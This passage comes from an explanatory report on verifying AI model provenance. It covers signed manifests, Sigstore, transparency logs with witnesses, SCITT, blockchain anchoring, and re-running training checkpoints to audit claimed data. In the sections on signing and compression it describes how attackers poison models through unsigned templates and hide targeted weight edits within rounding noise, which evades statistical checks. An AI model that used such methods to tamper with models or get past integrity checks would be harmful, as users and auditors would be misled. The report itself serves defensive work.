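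Hashing each file separately also saves time. If each processor core can hash 1 gigabyte per second, a single hash over all 26 gigabytes takes 26 seconds, while six cores hashing the six weight files at once take less than five. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of a file separately.

The table shows what the user's program would find if someone had changed the third weight file and added a script. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

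| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on the disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | 9c41 | 9c41 | Match |
| Weights 2 | e07b | e07b | Match |
| Weights 3 | 52fa | b81d | Changed |
| Weights 4 | 08d3 | 08d3 | Match |
| Weights 5 | c5e9 | c5e9 | Match |
| Weights 6 | 3f7a | 3f7a | Match |
| Tokenizer | 1d66 | 1d66 | Match |
| Chat template | a390 | a390 | Match |
| Script | None | 77c2 | Not listed |

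The program should refuse to load this model, even though the weights may have changed only because of a faulty download. If the attacker had also written b81d into the manifest, the file would match the manifest, but the manifest's signature would fail verification. The manifest does not cover the script. CoSAI suggests that model hubs could reject releases containing files not listed in the manifest.

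Signing a model's templates and settings matters as much as signing its weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) evaluated the common practice of signing only part of a release, such as the weights. People often edit templates and settings after signing, and the paper's attack used these unprotected files. According to its appendix, the attack would fail if the publisher signed the entire release and the user checked all of it when running the model.

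The timing of the check also matters, because someone could change a file on the disk after the user has checked the download. CoSAI recommends checking right after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory. OpenSSF also wants a check when a developer uses one model as the starting point for another.

### Tying the key to the developer

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed the manifest. The user still needs to know who holds that key, and OMS supports several ways to identify them.

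In the simplest arrangement, the developer publishes its own public key. Users must get the key through a channel that an attacker does not control, much as an auditor must find the bank's real address without relying on the company. This arrangement needs no outside service, so it suits a closed network, but the developer has to guard the secret key for as long as it is in use.

To issue a certificate, an authority checks the developer's identity and signs a statement linking the developer's name to its public key. Users who trust the authority can then accept keys from many developers without collecting each one. But the developer must still protect a long-lived private key, and users also depend on the authority to be careful.

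Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived secret signing key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training software identifies itself with a login token, similar to the one used when a person logs in to one website with an account from another. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log. Users can check the model years after the certificate has expired, because the log entry is evidence that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

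Anyone can obtain a Sigstore certificate for their own account, so an attacker can sign an altered model correctly under their own name. The command for checking a Sigstore signature therefore requires the user to specify the developer's identity and the login service that confirms it. Copying these details from the page that offers the altered model gives no protection, because the attacker could have put their own details there.

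A short-lived identity looks like the better choice for most public releases, since keys that last for years are easy to lose track of. If a company prefers to keep its signing activity out of a public log, OMS allows it to run a private Sigstore service, but outsiders may then be unable to check the log for suspicious entries.

### Who signs and who checks

The available figures on signing are low and mostly old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits, which are signed records of changes to a repository, in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. This figure and the one Meiklejohn and colleagues cite both predate OMS, and a rate for the new format could be quite different.

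Outsiders also had trouble checking the few signatures that existed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own "verified" label. That label is of little use to someone worried that an intruder has tampered with the site.

The clearest example of adoption is NVIDIA, which has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI guidance that NVIDIA staff helped write. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes a tool that can check such signatures automatically on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. The software company Red Hat distributes a version of it. The tool checks only jobs that carry a particular label, so it skips a job if an administrator forgets to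 add it. None of these works measured how often users verify a model before running it.

CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity. At the first level, the developer signs the model so that users can check its origin and detect changes. The second level adds signed links between a model and the models or data it came from. At the third level, the developer also signs structured statements about how it trained and tested the model. The user's software then accepts or rejects the model according to a written policy, which might exclude models trained on untrusted data.

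These statements are still the developer's own, and someone else has to discover any that are false, as with an executive's certification of accounts. CoSAI recommends that users stop trusting a developer found to have signed a false statement.

CoSAI sometimes overstates what signing can do. It claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature might help a producer show that someone else altered the model, but if the defect was there when the producer signed, the signature is evidence against the producer. CoSAI also writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true only for users who reject models without a valid signature, and even they could receive an old version with a known flaw, because its signature remains valid.

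### Stolen keys

Someone who steals a long-lived key can sign altered models that pass every check. When the developer discovers the theft, it can tell users to stop accepting the key, but they would then also reject its genuine models signed with that key. Because the thief can backdate signatures, users cannot safely tell genuine signatures from forged ones unless an independent party recorded when the developer made each one. Without that record, the developer has to sign its old models again with a new key. A transparency log reduces the damage because its entries show which signatures existed before the theft.

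Sigstore leaves no long-lived signing key to steal, but an attacker can take over the developer's account or signing machine and request a certificate in the developer's name. If a rogue insider releases a model as if the company had signed it, the log makes the release visible, but the company has to watch for entries it did not make. Sigstore's announcement goes further and suggests that the log will stop such releases.

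A signature does not reveal tampering that happened before signing. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, the attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result itself. CoSAI gives the attack as an example of the danger of leaked keys, but it is a better example of tampering before signing, which a short-lived certificate would not have prevented. The equivalent for a model would be an insider who alters the weights or the training code before the signing program runs.

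A developer can lower both risks by separating duties, so that the people who can change a model cannot also approve its signature. An auditor could test this control the way they would test the furniture maker's invoice software, by trying to sign a model without the required approval.

### Compressed and fine-tuned models

Many changes that break a signature are harmless. One is compressing the model by rounding its weights, as in the quantized models that Liu and Tsai surveyed. To show that a compressed model came from the signed original, someone has to repeat the compression and compare the results.

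The original weights and any other data needed for the compression were available, at least in principle, for 148 of the 198 repositories. But only 19 of the 198 listed even the version of the compression software, let alone how the publisher had built it.

This matters because different builds can round differently. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round the product first. With numbers kept to three digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 with one rounding, but to 0.01 if the processor first rounds the product to 5.61. In one test, Liu and Tsai found that this difference changed 0.22% of the weights, so the hashes no longer matched, though there was no measurable effect on quality. The other missing detail was which parts of the model the publisher had compressed less heavily than the rest.

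Liu and Tsai advise verifiers against accepting a file that is nearly the same, because only an exact match rules out small, deliberate edits. In a model with 1.1 billion compressed weights, someone cheating could make about two million small, randomly placed changes without exceeding the differences that honest builds produce. Liu and Tsai also made a targeted change, small enough to escape all their statistical tests, that made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

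They therefore propose a new signed link, made by whoever compresses the model. It would contain:

- a hash of the original weights
- the exact compression settings for each part of the model
- a hash of the calibration file
- the software version and how it was built
- the tokenizer, chat template and other non-weight parts

The calibration file holds statistics about which weights matter most. Publishers need to supply it because Liu and Tsai could not recreate it. They started from the same text as one publisher, but none of the 186 sets of values they computed matched exactly. Independent parties would then repeat the compression and publish whether their result matched, so that ordinary users would not have to repeat it.

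The proposal looks practical for new files. A single compiler setting made the rounding agree on the two types of processor that Liu and Tsai tested, though it was still not the default in September 2026. Older files may be impossible to reproduce. None of Liu and Tsai's attempts matched one file from an earlier software version, even though its publisher had named the version and supplied the calibration file.

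Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, is harder to verify. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the fictional developer's model on medical texts. CoSAI would have the hospital sign the new model and include a reference to the original. If the developer later finds a flaw in its release, the hospital can see that its own model is affected. An outsider can check the developer's signature on the original and the hospital's on the new model, but must trust the hospital's claim that it started from that release and used the data it names. Repeating the fine-tuning would not usually reproduce the same weights.

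### Hugging Face after the July 2026 intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face shows how limited a hub's assurances can be when few publishers have signed their files. In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face described its own software packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) as "verified clean", but for other files it reported only "no evidence of tampering". It did not explain how it reached either conclusion.

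Hugging Face published a longer technical report on July 27. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the report states that the company's published images and packages matched their expected hashes, which explains how it checked its own software. The noze article also says that hosted models and datasets were not affected, but it mentions no hash comparison for them.

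The intruder had also obtained permission to change some of the company's source code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that someone could have had the access to make an unauthorized software release even if investigators found none. A search for suspicious activity depends on complete logs and on investigators recognizing what they see. Publishers who had recorded hashes of their own uploads elsewhere before the intrusion could compare their models with those hashes, which would not require complete logs or investigators' judgment.

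## Keeping the record in a public log or on a blockchain

A publisher can store a model's hashes away from the model hub to help detect tampering by an intruder at the hub. This does not protect outsiders against the publisher, who can replace the stored hashes as easily as the files. For outsiders to rely on the record, it has to be kept where the publisher cannot change it without being noticed.

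### What a signature leaves open

Suppose the fictional developer signs a statement in January containing the root of its training data. In June a novelist sues, claiming that the data includes pirated copies of her books. The developer deletes the books from its copy of the data, computes a new root, and signs a new statement containing that root and dated January. The signature is valid, because the signer can write any date in the text it signs. If the developer destroys the original statement and nobody else has a copy, checking the signature will not reveal the swap.

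A developer can make its records harder to alter unnoticed by chaining them, so that each entry contains the hash of the one before. If someone alters the January entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the February entry. But whoever controls the whole file can quickly recompute every later entry. The chain then exposes the change only to an outsider who kept one of the original later hashes.

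A transparency log gives outsiders those hashes and a quick way to check that each new version of the log only adds to the previous one.

### Adding and checking an entry

Suppose a log already holds seven entries when the developer submits its January statement. The log's keeper, which should be a separate organization, checks the signature and adds the statement as entry 8. It then builds a Merkle tree over all eight entries and signs the root together with the number of entries. If h(1–4) is the joint hash of entries 1 to 4, and so on, then

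root of 8 = H( h(1–4), H( h(5–6), h(7–8) ) )

The keeper sends the developer an inclusion proof, which shows that the statement is in the log. It works like the proof for a document in the training data and here consists of the hash of entry 7, h(5–6) and h(1–4). The developer can store the proof and the signed root as a receipt to show people later, even if the log is offline.

An auditor who looked at the log when it held six entries will have kept an older signed root:

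root of 6 = H( h(1–4), h(5–6) )

To show that nobody has changed those six entries, the keeper supplies a consistency proof, in this case h(1–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8). The auditor combines the first two hashes and checks that they give the old root, then combines all three and checks that they give the new one. If the keeper had altered, removed or reordered any of the six entries, it could not find three hashes that pass both checks. The auditor does not need to read the entries. Like an inclusion proof, a consistency proof stays short even in a very large log.

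In the novelist's case, a log would show that the developer added the substitute statement in June, after the original. If the developer had never logged the original, the June entry would be the first record of any statement, and the novelist's lawyers could ask why there was no earlier one.

### A keeper with two logs

A dishonest keeper could still maintain two logs. The auditor might see one with the original statement as entry 8, while the court sees one with the substitute in that position. Each log is consistent with itself, so every proof works. The auditor and the court might never compare their roots, but if they did, they would find two different roots for a log of eight entries, both signed by the keeper, which would prove that the keeper had cheated.

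Independent organizations called witnesses make this comparison routine. Each witness stores the last root it saw. When the keeper publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the root only if the new log extends the old one. Users reject any root without enough witness signatures.

The number required matters. With five witnesses and a rule that users need three signatures, the keeper must collect six signatures for its two logs, so at least one witness has to sign both. An honest witness would refuse. In general, if there are n witnesses and users require k signatures,

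witnesses who must cheat ≥ 2k − n

Requiring four of the five raises the number of witnesses who would have to cheat to three, but then the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline. Requiring only two gives no protection, because the keeper can show each log to a different pair. The formula also holds only if the witnesses are independent, since five witnesses under the developer's control are no better than one.

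Witnesses do not judge the content of the entries, so a developer still has to watch for false statements made in its name, though monitoring software can search for them.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate to confirm the site's public key. An attacker who breaks into a certificate authority can issue a valid certificate to an impostor. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for ones it never requested.

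Browser makers enforce the system. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* says that Chrome already warned users about sites with unlogged certificates, and that Google set a deadline of June 15, 2026, for authorities to log every certificate they issue. A site whose certificate is missing from the logs risks losing visitors. AI has no equally strong check that the records are complete. A user's software could reject any model without a receipt, but this would not cover models and datasets that a developer keeps private.

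Running a busy log has been expensive. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, has moved to publishing its logs as fixed files instead of answering each query from a database. Its *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) reports that this makes it easier to run very large logs with "comparatively modest resources".

MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency*, which opposes the new design, quotes Let's Encrypt as saying that its older logs cost "approaching seven figures" a year. MerkleMap thinks this is far too high. It calculates that 20 terabytes of database storage would cost $27,600 a year at Amazon's published price, and that the whole database should cost no more than $200,000. Storage is only part of the cost, so the $27,600 figure is weak evidence for MerkleMap's view. In any case, a log of model releases would have far fewer entries than a log of web certificates,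 and many developers could share it.

Operators are shutting down the older logs. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, scheduled Let's Encrypt's older logs to shut down on February 28, 2026. Browsers still required certificate authorities to use at least one older log, but DeBlasio (2025), in *removal of one-6962-log requirement*, proposed on behalf of the Chrome team to drop that rule. Disputes over training data may arise years after training, so developers and auditors should keep their own receipts rather than rely on a particular log still running.

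### Rekor

Sigstore records signatures, including those on models, in a transparency log called Rekor. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version, which also publishes the log as fixed files. Sigstore periodically freezes the current log and starts a new one, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a yearly cycle. An auditor following one developer over five years would have to search several logs.

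Rekor's old log returned a signed time with each entry. Since the redesign, the user's software instead gets the time from a separate timestamp service, which signs a hash of the data together with the current time. Users may choose a private timestamp service. A developer that runs its own could put any time on a signature, so an auditor should check who ran the service.

The new log also does not store the longer signed statements about how someone built or trained a model, so developers have to keep those themselves. If the fictional developer loses its statement, the log still shows that the developer registered something with a particular hash, but not what it was.

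When Sigstore announced the new log, it promised to add witnessing but had not yet done so. NVIDIA's later documentation lists witnessing among the log's features. Anyone relying on a Rekor entry should still check that the proof includes witnesses' signatures. Without those signatures, they have to trust Sigstore not to show different logs to different people.

### SCITT

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has extended the idea to signed statements of any kind through a project called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). In June 2026, it published the project's main standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues.

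Birkholz and colleagues compare registering a statement to having it notarized. The service that keeps the log checks who signed the statement and whether it meets the service's published policy, then adds it to the log and returns a receipt. The fictional developer could register the root of its data, an auditor could register a report on the same model, and a researcher could register a finding that contradicts both. Anyone who wants to correct a statement adds a new one, and the old one stays in the log.

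According to the standard, registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", and issuers can register some statements and withhold others. The IETF advises users not to accept statements without a receipt from a service they trust. This helps users reject unregistered statements they are shown, but it cannot reveal statements that are never shown to anyone.

The standard also lets a service whose signing key has been stolen roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. This is sensible if the service is honest, but a dishonest one could invent a theft to remove awkward entries. Issuers and witnesses who had kept their old receipts and roots could at least show what had been removed.

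SCITT is still new, and a companion standard for its software interface was in final editing as of late 2026, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. The page also lists 39 related documents, many of them proposals about AI. One would link the release of model weights to hardware attestation when the model starts running, and another covers evaluation criteria set before a test. Individuals can submit these proposals without the IETF's endorsement, so the list is evidence of interest but not of adoption.

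### Write-once storage and SEC Rule 17a-4

Financial regulators have long worried about companies rewriting their own records. SEC Rule 17a-4, which governs how American brokers preserve their business records, once required brokers to keep electronic records in write-once storage, where no one can overwrite or erase a file. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that brokers may now use a system with a full audit trail instead.

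Suppose a clerk changes a customer's order from 1,000 shares to 100. Write-once storage keeps the original and stores the correction as a separate record. With an audit trail, the current record may show only 100, but the system must keep the time of the change, the identity of the person who made it (where applicable), and enough information to recreate the original.

The rule also requires someone to promise in writing to provide the records to regulators. This used to be an outside party with its own access to the system, but a broker may now appoint one of its executives instead. That is probably cheaper and simpler, but it removes a check by someone outside the company. A cloud provider that stores the records must also promise not to obstruct regulators.

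Neither kind of storage stops a broker from entering a false order or leaving out a real one. The rule works mainly because regulators can examine the records and punish the broker. An AI developer can buy the same storage, but outsiders with no right to inspect it have to trust that the company did not load a revised history into a new system. The developer could reduce that risk, while keeping the records private, by publishing a root hash of them in a transparency log every day.

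### The case for a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. They agree on each new block of entries, and each block contains the hash of the previous one. To rewrite an old entry on a large public blockchain such as Bitcoin, an attacker would have to redo all the later blocks and overtake the computers that are still extending the honest version. With Bitcoin, that would generally take more computing power than all the honest participants have.

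Developers can anchor a record on a blockchain without putting their data there. The fictional developer only needs to include the 32-byte root in a transaction. It can also combine a day's statements into one Merkle tree and anchor them all for a single fee.

O'Reilly's *Why Build a Blockchain Truth Machine for AI?* makes a much broader case. It compares an AI system to a cake from a stranger, which people eat only if they trust the person offering it. It proposes giving each system a factsheet, like the safety data sheet for a hazardous chemical, that covers its purpose, training data, performance, known biases and other critical facts. Because someone could tamper with any step of development, it also proposes building a tamper-evident ledger into every part of the project.

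Blockchains have advantages over a log with one keeper. The record can outlive both the developer and the log's keeper. A data supplier, a developer and an auditor who distrust one another need not agree on who should keep the record. Any one participant would also find it hard to block an entry, which could matter to a whistleblower whose statement a log's keeper refuses to accept. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists this resistance to censorship as a distinctive feature of blockchains. It also notes that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other blockchains have had several.

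### What an anchor proves

If a developer falsely states in a factsheet that a model has no known bias, the blockchain will preserve that statement, so "truth machine" is a misleading name. Allen and colleagues discuss a related limit of oracles, which are systems that bring outside data to a program. An oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

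The blockchain shows that the anchored statement existed by roughly the time of the block and has not changed since. The statement could be much older, but the developer can show that it is recent by including in it something that nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of the latest block.

A developer can still mislead a court with a genuine date by recording several versions of its data and later revealing only one. Suppose that in January it anchors the roots of two versions, one with the pirated novels and one without, from two accounts that nobody can connect to it. When the lawsuit arrives in June, the developer reveals only the clean version. The January date is real and the hash matches, but the developer chose the version after learning what the dispute was about. A transparency log that records the signer's identity gives better protection, because both statements would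 appear under the developer's name and the novelist's lawyers could ask about the other one. If the developer had registered one version under another name, it could not later present that entry as its own signed statement. Blockchain users can get similar protection by accepting anchors only from an account that the developer has publicly identified in advance.

If the fictional developer runs most of the computers that maintain a private blockchain, it can rewrite the ledger almost as easily as its own database, so using a blockchain does not guarantee that the record is independent of the developer. Allen and colleagues warn that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralized in name only.

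The table compares the three ways of keeping a record.

| | Company's write-once storage | Transparency log | Hash on a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Ordinary storage, plus staff to manage access | Low for users of a shared log, but potentially high for the operator of a busy one | A fee per transaction, which many statements can share |
| Privacy | The records can stay inside the company | Entries may be public. Hashes hide the contents, but timing and names can reveal activity | The hash and its timing are public and practically permanent |
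| Whom outsiders must trust | The company, its administrators and any storage provider | The keeper, or enough of the witnesses | Most of the network's computing power or other voting power, rather than one keeper |
| Main weakness | The company may replace the entire system | A keeper without witnesses can show two versions | Users may not know what else the developer anchored |

For most developers, the best arrangement is to keep the full records in write-once storage and register their roots in a transparency log with independent witnesses. Occasionally anchoring the log's root on a public blockchain would be a cheap backup in case the keeper and several witnesses collude, but there is little reason to put more than that on a blockchain. With all three methods, the developer must still keep the underlying files, because nobody can recover a dataset from its hash.

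### Proof of reserves

Cryptocurrency exchanges, which hold coins for their customers, have tried to reassure the public about their finances with cryptographic records. In a proof-of-reserves report, an exchange typically shows that it controls certain addresses on a blockchain, for instance by signing a message with their secret keys, and anyone can look up how many coins those addresses hold. CoinDesk's *Crypto Sector’s Reserve Reports Can’t Be Trusted, Says U.S. Audit Watchdog* (2023) gives the example of Kraken, which reported holding $19 billion in bitcoin and ether.

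Such a report can be correct and still hide insolvency. Suppose an exchange owes its customers 9,000 bitcoin but has only 7,000. On December 30 it borrows another 3,000, and the next day it proves that it controls 10,000.

| | What the report proves | Full position on December 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin held | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bitcoin owed to customers | Nothing | 9,000 |
| Bitcoin owed to the lender | Nothing | 3,000 |
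| Surplus or shortfall | Nothing | Shortfall of 2,000 |

On January 2 the exchange repays the loan and is left with 7,000 bitcoin against the 9,000 it owes. The signatures and the blockchain balances were genuine. The exchange proved the existence of its assets but offered no evidence of the completeness of its debts, which is the assertion that matters most for debts.

*Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), a PCAOB staff advisory, concludes that these reports are not audits and provide no "meaningful assurance", and that PCAOB inspectors do not review the work. According to the advisory, the procedures behind the reports probably do not cover liabilities or reveal whether the exchange borrowed the assets. The reports describe only one moment and give no assurance about internal controls. In some engagements, the exchange's managers choose the procedures,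 and the outside firm reports only what it found. Managers also decide whether to publish the results.

The staff are right that customers could easily mistake such a report for an audit, but "no meaningful assurance" goes a little too far, since a proof of 10,000 bitcoin rules out the possibility that the exchange holds none. Some accounting firms had already stopped doing this work before the advisory appeared. Accounting Today reports that Armanino and Prager Metis offered it until their former client FTX, a large exchange, collapsed in November 2022.

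An exchange can improve its report by putting every customer's balance into a Merkle tree and publishing the total. Each customer can then check that the total includes their balance, so an exchange that leaves out many customers risks being caught. The tree would not include the lender of the 3,000 bitcoin.

The fictional developer's data root resembles the simpler report, and a dataset the developer used but never recorded is like the exchange's missing loan. But the exchange's customers know what it owes them, whereas a novelist usually cannot tell whether a developer copied her book.

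## Checking the training by re-running parts of it

A developer can register the root of its training data and the hash of its model in a public log even if it trained the model on other data. Suppose the fictional developer registers a collection without the pirated novels, along with a model it trained on a collection containing them. An auditor who checks both fingerprints will correctly find that neither the data nor the model has changed since January. But the fingerprints don't show whether the model was trained on the registered data. Similarly, a company could show its auditor genuine invoices and a sales total that nobody calculated from them.

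A financial auditor can check a total by adding up the invoices. The equivalent check for a model is to repeat its training, which costs far too much to do routinely. Choi and colleagues point out that a government auditing this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Auditors therefore need a way to repeat only part of the training.

### Restarting from a checkpoint

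An auditor can re-run part of the training because the training transcript contains the order of the data, the settings, the code and the checkpoints. To check segment 42 of the fictional run, the auditor loads checkpoint 41, trains for 1,000 steps on the 10.7 million documents that the transcript lists for that segment, and compares the result with checkpoint 42. If the developer used very different documents, the two sets of weights will be too far apart to pass the check.

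This check does not show how the developer arrived at checkpoint 41. But each segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with, so if all 100 segments are genuine, they connect the starting weights to the finished model.

The auditor cannot just compare hashes, because even an honest re-run gives slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that a graphics processor may split a long sum into thousands of parts, and that different processors combine the parts in different orders. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that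 a mismatched hash after re-running a training job therefore proves nothing.

Instead, the auditor measures how far apart the two results are. The distance between two checkpoints is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. If W₄₁ and W₄₂ are the developer's checkpoints and Ŵ₄₂ is the auditor's result, the normalised reproduction error is

error = distance(Ŵ₄₂, W₄₂) ÷ average of distance(Ŵ₄₂, W₄₁) and distance(W₄₂, W₄₁)

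Suppose the developer's weights moved a distance of 10.0 during the segment, the auditor's moved 10.2, and the two results are 0.3 apart. The error is the gap divided by the average distance moved, 0.3 ÷ 10.1, or about 3%. The division matters because the same gap would be a large error if the weights had barely moved.

The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a limit, which they can set by repeating honest training several times and measuring how much the results vary. The limit must be loose enough for honest developers to pass but strict enough to catch false data. It is a little like materiality in a financial audit, except that materiality depends on what would matter to a reader of the financial statements, while this limit depends on hardware noise. A change smaller than the noise could still affect how the model behaves.

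Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn remove the noise instead. Their software adds numbers in the same order and rounds them the same way on every supported processor. They used it to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters and published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and expect an exact match, and the company hopes many volunteers will together cover the whole run.

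Exact matching allows no margin of error that could conceal a false result. However, the fixed order slows the computation somewhat, a developer has to adopt the software before training starts, and this version of the scheme requires the developer to publish everything. The run's final hash is good evidence only for the steps that somebody has repeated, although Donaghy and colleagues write that it definitively proves how they trained the model.

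### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned re-running into a formal procedure. They intended it to let the owner of a stolen model prove that they trained it, and to let a developer who hires outside computers check the work those computers did.

During training, the owner logs the weights at regular intervals, the data used in each step, hashes of that data, and the settings. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it with a date. If a dispute arises, the verifier tests whether the starting weights look random, re-runs selected parts of the training, and checks that the results match the logged weights within a tolerance. The owner can keep its data private until a dispute arises, and the logged hashes prevent it from inventing data later to fit the weights.

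To save computation, the verifier re-runs only the parts of training that changed the weights most in each pass through the data. Honest training usually moves in small steps, so an unusually large change may be a sign of forgery. But a developer who knows this rule also knows that the parts with smaller changes will go unchecked. Financial auditors avoid this problem by checking a random sample as well as the items they find suspicious, and Choi and colleagues do the same.

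The starting weights need evidence too. If they came from another model, Jia and colleagues require a proof for that model as well. The hospital that fine-tuned the fictional developer's model would have to supply the developer's log along with its own. Without this rule, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random start.

Jia and colleagues aimed to make forging a log at least as expensive as honest training. That is a reasonable standard for ownership disputes, because a thief who has to pay for the full training gains little from the theft, but it is too weak for an audit of training data. A developer that wants to hide its data has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay again for a convincing false record. Choi and colleagues report that later researchers also found weaknesses in the original procedure.

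### Fixing the order of the data in advance

Choi and colleagues set out to handle a developer with plenty of computing power. They call their version Proof-of-Training-Data. A re-run can show that the claimed data leads from one checkpoint to the next, but a developer free to choose the starting weights and the order of the data might adjust them until a false dataset fits. The safeguard is to remove that freedom by calculating both from the data itself:

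seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r )

Here d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a random number the developer picks so it can run more than one experiment on the same data. A public program turns the seed into the starting weights and the reading order. The auditor needs only the document hashes and r to repeat the calculation.

If the developer later replaces even one document, the seed changes and the program produces an unrelated order. In the fictional run, a document would have about a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in the segment in which it was actually used for training. The false transcript would conflict with the checkpoints almost everywhere, even though the datasets are nearly identical.

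The developer has to calculate the seed before training, so the method cannot help with models that already exist. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts during training, because nobody can hash that data in advance. Developers often use reinforcement learning in the later stages of training a chatbot, so those stages would need other evidence.

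### The memorisation test

The auditor still needs a cheap way to tell whether the checkpoints fit the claimed order. Choi and colleagues found one in the way language models learn. Just after a model has trained on a document, it predicts that document a little better than similar documents it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. They measure it as

memorisation of d = average prediction error on unseen documents − prediction error on d

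Suppose that at checkpoint 41 the model's error on a certain document is 3.00, the same as its average error on the unseen documents, so the document's memorisation is 0. At checkpoint 42 the average for the unseen documents has fallen to 2.98, while the error on this document has fallen to 2.90. Its memorisation has risen to 0.08, which suggests that the model was trained on it during segment 42.

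One document is weak evidence, so the auditor samples many and checks whether each one's jump is above the median for documents from the whole run. If the claimed order is false, about half should be above it. If 65 out of 100 are above the median, the order is probably genuine, since a false order would give a result that high only about 0.2% of the time.

A similar comparison can show whether the developer skipped documents that it claims to have used. By definition, 10% of the unseen documents have jumps below the 10th percentile for that group. If only 1% of the documents in a segment have jumps that low, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the segment.

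Choi and colleagues tested these methods on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained themselves, and on published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. For the smallest Pythia model, the estimate of skipped documents was too loose to be useful. The test detected simulated transcripts that joined two separate training runs, because the later checkpoints showed no trace of the earlier data.

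The memorisation test cannot find extra documents, because the auditor does not know which documents to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to the training data for one segment of the GPT-2 run, the test showed nothing unusual. They could still detect the addition, because the weights changed more than usual during that segment and a re-run produced different weights.

The quoted cost of as little as 1.3% of the original training covers only the cheap tests. The auditor measures prediction errors on four samples, each equal to 1% of the data, and measuring an error takes about a third as much computing as training on the same document:

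4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%

Re-running 20 of the fictional developer's 100 segments would add another 20% to the compute used for training. The tests that need little compute can reduce that amount by showing which segments to re-run, but they cannot replace re-running.

Choi and colleagues describe their methods as heuristics and a first proposal. Their verifier sees the training data, the weights and the code, which many companies would refuse to hand over, so they suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. They also concede that the methods are likely to miss small additions to the data, and so cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. An auditor using these methods would probably miss the novelist's books among a billion documents.

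### How many segments to re-run

The auditor's chance of catching a false transcript depends on how many segments are false and how many the auditor re-runs. Suppose that five of the 100 segments are false and the auditor picks 20 at random. The chance that all five are among the 80 unchecked segments is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

so the auditor has a 68% chance of picking at least one. If only one segment is false, the chance is 20%. The table assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment, which the tolerance does not guarantee.

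| Segments re-run | Chance of catching five false segments | Chance of catching one false segment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 20% |
| 45 | 95% | 45% |
| 95 | Over 99.99% | 95% |

Someone looking for a single false segment would have to repeat nearly all the training to be as confident as the auditor of the furniture maker's invoices. Random re-running is therefore a poor way to catch a single false segment, though it is a reasonable defence against widespread falsification.

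Shorter segments help when the false steps are close together. If the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints instead of 100, the auditor could re-run 200 short segments with the same amount of computation as 20 long ones. A false stretch of 1,000 steps would fill ten segments instead of one, and the chance of catching it would rise from 20% to 89%. But the checkpoints would take up 26 terabytes instead of 2.6.

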